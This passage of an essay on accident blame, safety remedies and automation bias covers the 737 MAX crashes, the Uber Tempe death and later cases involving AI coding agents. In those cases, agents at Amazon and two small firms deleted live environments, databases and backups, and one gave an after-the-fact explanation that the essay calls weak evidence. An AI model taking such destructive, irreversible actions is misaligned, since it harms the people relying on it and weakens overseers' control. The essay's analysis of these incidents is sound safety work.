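The House committee's 2020 report explains why pilots knew so little about MCAS. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual, and the FAA agreed.

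This is unusually direct evidence for the organisational explanation, because a commercial decision kept thousands of pilots from learning about a system they might have to counteract. It is also evidence for protecting skill, since the decision deprived them of practice. However, the pilots lacked this skill because they had never had a chance to acquire it, not because they had lost it through disuse.

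### The argument over the Ethiopian crew

An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Pilots had been able to read about MCAS for four months by then, so the crew's performance attracted more attention. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the crew's actions in its comments on the Ethiopian report.

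Shortly after take-off, one of the angle sensors failed and the captain's column began to shake. The procedure, which pilots must know from memory, was to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and the automatic throttle, and lower the nose. The crew only lowered the nose. Warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed appeared within seconds, but neither pilot mentioned them, and the BEA thinks they probably never saw them. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt. It aimed for a false minimum speed of more than 340 knots, lowered the nose and disconnected after 33 seconds. The engines stayed at take-off thrust throughout.

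All of this happened before MCAS activated. When the flaps came in, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain pulled on the column with 100 to 125 pounds of force but used the electric trim switch, which would have removed the load, for only two seconds. When MCAS acted again, he used the switch for nine seconds, which cancelled the second movement but not the first. The crew then cut power to the stabiliser, as the emergency instructions required, when it was at 2.3 units. They now had to move it with a hand wheel, which was too hard to turn at that speed. They apparently restored the power in the last minute of the flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

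After the Lion Air crash, the FAA noted in its emergency instructions that pilots could use the electric trim switch to relieve the load on the control column before cutting power to the trim. The Ethiopian crew cut the power too soon. A pilot who had practised the sequence in a simulator might have known to wait, but a written note is easy to miss or forget when the column is shaking.

The Ethiopian investigators' final report, published in December 2022, named MCAS as the only probable cause and described its action as unrecoverable. The NTSB disagreed. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the agency's view that "appropriate crew management of the event" would have saved the aircraft. The Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault in the sensor, while the NTSB and the BEA thought a bird had hit it. In January 2023, according to Flightradar24, the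 NTSB added that the report had changed substantially after the NTSB reviewed it.

Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the Americans and the French asked for more on crew performance after the first draft, but the second draft still focused on MCAS alone. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for the FAA and the NTSB, accepted Boeing's responsibility but told AviationPros in *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the Ethiopian report was "deeply flawed" and seemed to hide clear shortcomings of the crew and the airline. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, feared that such criticism would raise doubts about the main cause of both crashes.

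The journalist and pilot William Langewiesche went further than the French and American agencies. He argued in 2019 that both crashes were mainly failures of airmanship, which he thought had declined because airlines had grown so quickly.

The French criticism is the most useful, partly because it covers the airline as well as the pilots. The first officer had about 300 flying hours in total and seems to have been overwhelmed from the moment the control column shook. The airline had sent out the new information about MCAS only through an electronic document system, so it could not check that pilots had read and understood it. The BEA counted this as a contributing factor and regretted that the Ethiopian report did not examine the crew's training or the company's organisation. By leaving out the crew's mistakes, that report also protected the airline's managers from scrutiny.

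The crew probably could have recovered, in the sense that a correct sequence of actions existed, but it is much less clear that an ordinary crew would have found it. The BEA reports that crews in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to keep using the trim switch. But those crews presumably knew what the sessions were about, while the Ethiopian captain did not know what was wrong with his aircraft. Of the three crews who met a false activation of MCAS in these events, one saved the aircraft. Three crews are too few to estimate a success rate, but one recovery in three is hard to reconcile with a design that depended on crews succeeding almost every time.

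### Which single change would have been enough

Each cause was necessary, so many different changes could have prevented each crash. Some of these changes are more certain to have worked than others, and only some would have prevented both crashes.

| Change | Lion Air | Ethiopian Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree | Almost certainly enough | Almost certainly enough |
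| The repair shop calibrates the sensor correctly | Enough | Irrelevant, because the sensor failed in flight |
| The previous crew reports everything and mechanics keep the aircraft on the ground | Enough | Irrelevant |
| Pilots receive a written explanation of MCAS | Perhaps enough | Not enough, because the airline had already sent one |
| Pilots practise the whole emergency in a simulator | Perhaps enough | Perhaps enough |
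| Regulators ground the aircraft after the first crash | Too late | Enough |

Comparing the sensors is the best fix for these two crashes, and Boeing made that change before the aircraft returned to service. It does not depend on what any pilot knows. Boeing could have seen the need for it before the crashes, because one of its engineers asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

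Grounding the aircraft would also have been reasonable at the time. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Simulator practice does worse on this test because it would only have improved the odds. But the test favours remedies that fit the last accident exactly. Software that compares two sensors doesn't help a crew with a burst pipe or a false fire alarm, while a crew that has learned to fly by hand through confusing warnings might cope better with several kinds of fault. Regulators required both the new software and simulator training before Boeing's MAX could return to service.

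### Who paid for the crash in Tempe

The MAX inquiries aimed to prevent the next crash, so they could compare several remedies. Courts decide who deserves punishment, and their answers can be very different, as a death in Tempe, Arizona, shows. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

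The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and did not predict where she was going. The engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with the test system. Vasquez was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash.

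The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers weakly and lacking measures against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had cameras in the cars but rarely checked the recordings, and a few months before the crash it had gone from two people in each car to one. Bainbridge's doubts that people can stay attentive through long watches apply almost directly here, although boredom did not force the driver to pick up her phone.

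In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The next year a grand jury in another county indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system similarly absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. She drew on the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009. Both led to much criticism of operators whose instruments or automation had confused them.

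Vasquez fits Elish's definition awkwardly because she had more control than it suggests. She could have watched the road, and Uber's rules forbade phone use. But the idea can still apply to an operator who is partly at fault, if her share of the blame is far larger than her share of control. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, even though Uber had decided how many people sat in the car and which braking systems were active.

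Elish's idea can also mislead. People who dismiss every criticism of an operator as an attempt to protect a company may lose useful information, as happened when the Ethiopian investigators said so little about how the airline taught its pilots. The MAX case also differed from Tempe in that prosecutors looked beyond the pilots. The US Justice Department reached a settlement of more than $2.5 billion with Boeing in 2021. But it then singled out an individual several levels below the executives, charging Mark Forkner, one of Boeing's former chief technical pilots, with deceiving the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

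### Where a just culture draws the line

Reason wanted companies to punish some acts, because staff lose respect for a system that tolerates recklessness. In 1997 he proposed a series of questions for telling those acts from honest mistakes, as his *just culture* requires. Did the person intend the action and its consequences? Did she knowingly break a safe and workable rule? Had the company trained and selected her properly? He also suggested a substitution test, which involves judging whether an equally qualified colleague might well have done the same.

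The questions are easy to answer for the operator at the hypothetical chemical plant. She meant to lower the pressure safely, she broke no rule, the company had closed her simulator, and any colleague would have been just as out of practice. Vasquez's case is harder. She broke a rule, presumably knowingly, but the result of the substitution test depends on how many other safety drivers looked at their phones on quiet nights, which Uber had hardly checked.

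Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objects that such questions only move the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as a workable rule or proper training. People who adapt a procedure to get the job done may look like violators only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the important question is who gets to make these judgments.

Dekker gives the example of a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three of his patients died during or soon after operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker points out that one could also ask whether surgeons should have regular skill checks, as airline pilots do every six months, or why the hospital gave him medical students as assistants instead of junior doctors. Unlike a conviction, the first question leads towards protecting skill and the second towards changing the organisation.

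Dekker is right that guilt depends on judgement, but so does every other decision about fairness, and a company has to make some decision when a pilot turns up drunk. His stronger argument is about how prosecution affects safety. According to a study he cites, incident reports fell by 50 per cent after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near-collision. Incidents themselves are unlikely to have halved so suddenly, so controllers were probably reporting fewer of them. A European directive protects people who report incidents from prosecution except in cases of gross negligence, but the state that promises the protection also decides what counts as gross negligence. People have to report before they know what the state will decide, so they have good reason to keep quiet.

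Fear of blame can weaken both remedies because managers get fewer reports and operators get less practice, like the airline pilots who avoid manual flying when it is recorded.

### User error or AI error at Amazon

Companies that let AI agents change their software have begun having the same argument. In December 2025, an Amazon tool for exploring cloud costs stopped working in one region, in mainland China. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour outage, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

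Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company called the event extremely limited and said no customer had asked about it. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a computer-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classed the event as an AI malfunction and described the changes as unauthorised. An event that Amazon attributes to human error is therefore recorded as a machine error in a database whose entries researchers may later count.

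The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Someone gave the agent, or the engineer using it, too much access, and the agent used that access to do something destructive. In Reason's terms, the access setting was a latent condition, but Amazon's phrase "user error" makes it sound like a slip at the keyboard. Amazon sells agents like Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer blaming a person.

Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same mistake, but objects that an agent made this one. The objection matters if agents make such mistakes more often. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 changes a year and one in 100,000 is destructive, while an agent with the same access makes 10,000 changes a year and one in 10,000 is destructive. On average, the engineer makes a destructive change once in a hundred years and the agent makes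 one every year. An access setting that was good enough for people can therefore be a serious weakness for agents. Nobody has published the real rates for Kiro or for the engineers who use it.

Among other safeguards, Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. It might have chosen the same remedy if it had blamed the AI. Whether the engineer or the AI was at fault hardly matters for prevention, because tighter permissions would have stopped a mistake by either one.

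A second dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in a week. One kept customers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document first listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

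Amazon again called this user error and said the cause was unrelated to AI. But the engineer's mistake looks like automation bias, which involves both an automated aid and a person who relies on it too much. At least four changes might have prevented or limited the outage: an up-to-date wiki, a tool that warned about old sources, an engineer who checked the advice, or a system that contained the mistake. Amazon said it had updated its guidance to staff. The easiest fix may well have been to correct the wiki, but that would have removed only one source of bad advice.

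### When the user is also the manager

In smaller firms, the person who makes the mistake often also set up the controls. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using the agent Claude Code to update a website when it deleted the live system, including a database with years of course data. A small setup mistake on his new laptop had made the agent treat the real system as a duplicate to clean up. Grigorev blamed himself, according to Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it both plan and carry out the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. He recovered the data with help from his cloud provider.

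Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, gave a different account of a similar loss. A coding agent deleted his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, Crane spoke of "systemic failures" and blamed both the agent and the cloud provider, Railway, whose system wiped the backups when the database was deleted. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more weight on PocketOS's decision to let the agent work on live systems rather than in a test environment. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it answered that it had guessed instead of checking. That answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of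 why it acted.

Grigorev could have blamed the agent, as Crane did, for deleting a live system without checking what it was, and Crane could have blamed himself, as Grigorev did, for the access he allowed. In both cases, backups that the agent could not reach would have limited the damage, no matter who was to blame.

These accounts fit inattention and misplaced trust better than lost skill. None of them shows that an engineer had lost the ability to do the work by hand. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", and David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit described AI-written code that looked valid, might have passed a quick review, and would have crashed his company's database. Amazon's new rule requires a second person to review an engineer's change before it reaches the live system. How much that person catches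 will depend on whether she takes the time to read the change and still knows enough to see what is wrong.

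## Whether training or system changes prevent more harm

After its outages, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems. Hospital safety teams call this a double check, and many rank it as a weak remedy, along with training, warnings and new policies. Permissions that make it impossible to delete a live system would rank as a strong one. If this ranking is right, companies should generally spend money on barriers like these before training.

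### Why barriers rank above courses

The ranking comes from industrial safety, where engineers call it the hierarchy of controls. Removing a hazard ranks first, followed by replacing it with something safer, then engineering controls such as machine guards, and then administrative controls, which include training and procedures. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, trace the order to two main ideas: an accident cannot happen without its hazard, and people make mistakes, so remedies that don't rely on them are safer. The stronger remedies are also supposed to be harder to design and introduce.

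Many hospitals use a shorter version with three levels, which the Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool* traces to the patient safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* illustrates the levels with a woman who goes home from hospital without her own doctor learning the result of her chest x-ray. A year later she has advanced lung cancer. The weaker remedy is to update the policy on test results, and the intermediate one is to use a standard way of telling every such patient that she needs follow-up. The stronger remedy is software that flags the result in the discharge papers and requires the doctor to acknowledge it, though this still depends on the doctor reading the result before acknowledging it.

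The three levels group some training with organisational changes. Ordinary training is rated weak, but simulator training with regular refreshers is rated intermediate, and so is hiring more staff.

### The evidence from workplace injuries

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of attempts to prevent injuries. Engineering controls worked best, especially when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. For example, syringes with retracting needles protect every nurse once the hospital has thrown out the old ones, while a patient hoist protects only those who fetch it. Safety teaching and campaigns had no effect on their own, although the evidence was limited.

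The effects of training and system changes can be hard to separate, as needle injuries at a Birmingham hospital show. According to *Impact of safety needle devices on occupationally acquired needlestick injuries* (2006), staff reported 16.9 injuries per 100,000 devices in 2001. The rate was 13.9 in 2002, during an awareness campaign, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In 2003, when staff received only standard training, the rate was 20. It fell to 6 in 2004, when the hospital introduced three kinds of safety needle and trained staff to use them.

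*Interventions to prevent needle stick injuries among health care workers* reports a randomised trial in a Dutch hospital that came closer to a direct comparison. Researchers assigned 23 divisions, with 796 workers, to safety needles plus a workshop, the workshop alone, or neither. Injuries fell most in the divisions that got both. The trial can show what the needles added to the workshop, but because no division got the needles alone, it can't show whether the workshop made them more effective.

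Part of the apparent advantage of barriers may come from how researchers count injuries. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that 44 per cent of the studies counted injuries of every type, while engineering controls usually target one type. Suppose a training course halves eye injuries, which make up a tenth of all injuries at a factory. A researcher who counts only eye injuries will find a fall of 50 per cent. Total injuries will fall by only 5 per cent, which a researcher who counts every type may well miss.

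### What the critics say

Liberati and colleagues object that the ranking puts very different remedies in the same category. They classified 42 safety measures that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned. One replaced hazardous equipment, six were engineering controls, and the other 35 were administrative, which the ranking rates as weak. Only three of those 35 were training. The rest included a trolley stocked for treating sepsis, a pharmacist on the ward and less noise during important tasks. James Reason's method of rating a situation before acting would presumably be classed as weak too.

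Liberati and colleagues also argue that a remedy has to fit the hazard. If nurses miss sepsis because some patients have unusual symptoms, they need to learn those symptoms, and no guard or connector can replace that knowledge. Training also ranges from lectures to group simulations, and Liberati and colleagues see no reason to expect every form to work equally well.

These are good reasons not to reject a remedy because it ranks low. But Liberati and colleagues did not test whether any of the 42 measures reduced harm, so they have not shown that the ranking is wrong. The injury studies still support using a barrier where one fits the hazard and people cannot easily bypass it.

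### What hospitals do after an incident

Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident*, collected 4,579 recommendations that hospitals had made after investigating their own incidents. These are some of the types:

| Recommendation | Rank | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weak | 1,257 | 27.5% |
| New procedure, memo or policy | Weak | 676 | 14.8% |
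| Change to an existing policy or guideline | Intermediate | 306 | 6.7% |
| Standard equipment or process | Strong | 66 | 1.4% |
| More staff or less work | Intermediate | 17 | 0.4% |
| Engineering control that prevents an error | Strong | 16 | 0.3% |
| Simulator training with refreshers | Intermediate | 13 | 0.3% |

Changes to equipment, software and buildings made up at most about 5 per cent of the recommendations. Another 14 per cent were too vague to classify, including 280 that consisted only of "provide counseling".

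A newer Australian study found fewer weak recommendations but hardly more strong ones. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) examined 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023 in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* They rated 6 per cent of the recommendations strong, 51 per cent intermediate and 43 per cent weak. Training made up 16 per cent of all recommendations, and reviews of existing policies 18 per cent. In almost every report, the investigators said they had looked at the whole system, yet 47 per cent of the causes they listed concerned the people involved.

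Hospitals can order a training course within days, but a new syringe may have to be made by a manufacturer. Bowditch and colleagues add that investigators may doubt that managers will pay for changes larger than a course. However, *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that repeating a course for someone who has already learned its contents does not address the problem.

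Nobody has the figures to prove that hospitals keep having accidents because they choose weak remedies. None of the 11 studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed reported fully on whether incidents happened again. One reported that similar incidents recurred despite several investigations. In another, local managers rated 84 per cent of completed actions as making things better or much better, and none as making things worse, but they were judging their own hospitals' work. Counting later reports would not settle the matter either, because staff report only a minority of incidents, and a remedy that made them more willing to report could look like a failure.

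### Getting people to question wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by planting wrong advice and counting how many people follow it. The 2010 review that Gan and Gan cite found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias, and a newer trial found it in doctors trained in using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who received some wrong recommendations from a language model with a control group who received only correct ones. All the doctors could choose whether to consult the model. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the control group and 14 percentage points lower in the group given flawed advice, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Because every doctor had been trained, the trial can't show how much difference training makes, so it doesn't support AI-Rx's conclusion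 that automation bias "isn't an education problem".

The skill that comes with long experience gives some protection against wrong automated advice, but accuracy can still fall sharply. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the cases with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, a loss of almost half, among very experienced ones.

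Automation bias may be a smaller problem in everyday work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers judged unfamiliar cases. In an experiment on reading tissue samples, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of automation bias of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, which supports giving reviewers more time.

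Designers can also change when and how people see the advice. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such designs on 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, while others used a forcing design.

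| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| How complex the system seemed (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI did much better on those questions. Over-reliance fell from 64 to 48 per cent, a drop of 0.36 standard deviations. These figures combine the designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they do not isolate the effect of deciding first. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but not more mentally demanding.

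Forcing also seems to have led participants to reject some good advice. It raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, which was a quarter of the time, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right. If this rough estimate held for an AI that was wrong only one time in 20, forcing would gain about one correct answer in every hundred and lose about five. It would then be worth using only where following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

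Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias. Forcing also takes time. If deciding first adds 30 seconds to each of 200 daily reviews, it adds 100 minutes to a reviewer's work each day.

A simpler change is to make checking and correcting easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. Putting an "approve" button beside a long objection form is therefore bad design, however well the company trains its reviewers.

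### The best case for training

The training with the strongest support is *deliberate practice*, in which people repeat a specific skill, get feedback and try again. A 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan, found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional clinical training did. Because both groups in such a comparison receive training, the result doesn't show whether a hospital should train people or redesign their equipment.

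The difference between ordinary courses and simulator training with refreshers weakens the case for treating all training as one weak remedy. Among the recommendations that Lea and colleagues collected, those for ordinary training outnumbered those for simulator training with refreshers by almost a hundred to one. Hospitals may therefore be getting poor results from courses while rarely trying the kind of training with the best evidence.

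Newer research on AI also gives training some support. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also learn how to use them. But using good advice well is a different skill from spotting bad advice. A hospital could teach doctors to spot bad advice by having them practise on cases with planted errors and then showing them what they missed.

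### When the new system adds errors

One version of the ranking, in *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (2025), lists "automation and computerization" among the changes that work better than education. But computers can also introduce new errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of electronic prescribing in which wrong alerts led to more prescribing errors overall. In another study it cites, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

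A hospital can describe both an alert and a connector that fits only one kind of tube as changes to the system, but the ranking should treat them differently. The connector works even if a nurse is tired or trusts it too much, while the alert works only if she can tell whether it is right. AI reviewers that companies add to catch human mistakes are much closer to the alert.

### What lasts, and what it costs

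People forget training and leave their jobs, so employers have to keep paying for it. Design changes usually cost more at the start and less later. Suppose spending £60,000 a year on practice would reduce the hypothetical chemical plant's losses as much as a new alarm screen that costs £400,000 to install and £10,000 a year to maintain. After eight years, the screen would have cost less in total. If the owners expect to replace the whole control system in five years, they should pay for the practice.

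Some design changes require repeated spending. If a safety needle costs 10p more than an ordinary one, 100,000 of them cost an extra £10,000. At the Birmingham rates for 2003 and 2004, they would prevent 14 injuries, at about £700 per injury prevented. Software needs retesting whenever its supplier changes it, which may happen several times a year for an AI model.

Evidence that design changes keep working over the long term is limited. Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that engineering controls have a moderate effect for up to three years, but only limited evidence of a small effect after that. Few studies ran that long, so the weaker result may reflect a lack of data more than controls becoming less effective. They also found moderate evidence that programmes combining measures for individuals with changes to the organisation had strong effects after three years. These programmes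 were more likely to work if they included an engineering or administrative control.

### Counting lost expertise before automating

A company that automates a job usually counts the savings in wages but not the loss of skill. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a procedure for including that loss. They work at Santander's AI research lab, but the procedure is not the bank's official policy.

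To be fully automated, a job must pass five tests. The first is that automating it brings a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. The company then scores four risks from 0 to 1: lost expertise, lost resilience, exposure to regulation and lost trust. If lost expertise or lost resilience reaches 0.70, a person keeps the job. If exposure to regulation reaches 0.70, the AI does the work under human supervision, and if lost trust reaches 0.70, the AI assists while a person decides. A job that passes all five tests still needs human supervision if the weighted average of the four risks is 0.60 or more.

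The score for lost expertise is

0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality,

where codifiability means how fully someone could write down what the person knows. Suppose managers at the chemical plant rate the operator's job at 0.3 for codifiability, 0.7 for irreversibility and 0.8 for criticality. The score is 0.28 + 0.21 + 0.24, or 0.73, so she keeps the job. If they decide that her knowledge is easier to write down and raise codifiability to 0.5, the score drops to 0.65 and the job passes.

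The procedure also assumes that this risk grows by 0.03 a year as the AI takes over routine cases. The second score would reach 0.74 after three years, so the company could automate now if the job passed the other gates, but it would have to review the decision at that point. By then the operator may have left or forgotten how to run the column.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights by consensus within the lab and tried the procedure only on simplified examples. One example is a senior job that requires expert judgement and in which errors are serious. It scores about 0.56, which comfortably passes this gate.

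They also add up decisions across a whole process. If AI does at least 80 per cent of the work, measured by time, the company gets a warning about "automation debt", unless regulation requires a person at some step. In their example of a five-step loan process, one legally required human supervisor cancels the warning. Nobody has to check whether she can still assess a loan herself. The EU AI Act has the same gap.

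The procedure is useful mainly because it makes managers consider the loss before they automate. A simpler way to account for that loss is to budget for keeping people competent. If automation saves £200,000 a year, but practice for the people who take over when it fails costs £60,000, the real saving is £140,000.

### Common errors and rare emergencies

Most of this evidence concerns errors that happen often. A hospital can count needle injuries every month, see whether a new device reduces them and try something else if it does not. Barriers suit such errors well because engineers know what to block.

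The evidence is much weaker for the rare emergencies in which an operator has to take over from automation. Only four of the studies in the review by Dyreborg and colleagues measured fatal accidents, and the review covers injuries to workers, not failed take-overs. None of the studies described here randomly assigned operators to either practice or redesigned automation and then compared how they handled a failure.

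A single company could not settle the question by counting accidents. Suppose it has ten plants, each with one dangerous take-over every five years, and operators mishandle half of them. The company can expect three mishandled take-overs in three years. Even if it introduces practice sessions that have no effect, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will see one or none in the next three years. Its managers would then probably think the practice had worked.

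A simulator would give a much quicker answer. Researchers could randomly assign operators to receive practice, a redesigned display, both or neither, and then have them all face the same set of failures. These should include some failures that neither the trainers nor the designers had prepared for. For AI advice, the redesigned display could use the nudges that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested on doctors, which include colour-coded signals of confidence in each case.

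Until someone runs such a trial, Bainbridge's advice to choose based on the time available and the cost of stopping remains a sensible guide for failures that engineers can foresee. Engineers can't install a specific barrier against a failure nobody has foreseen, so practice is harder to replace in those cases.
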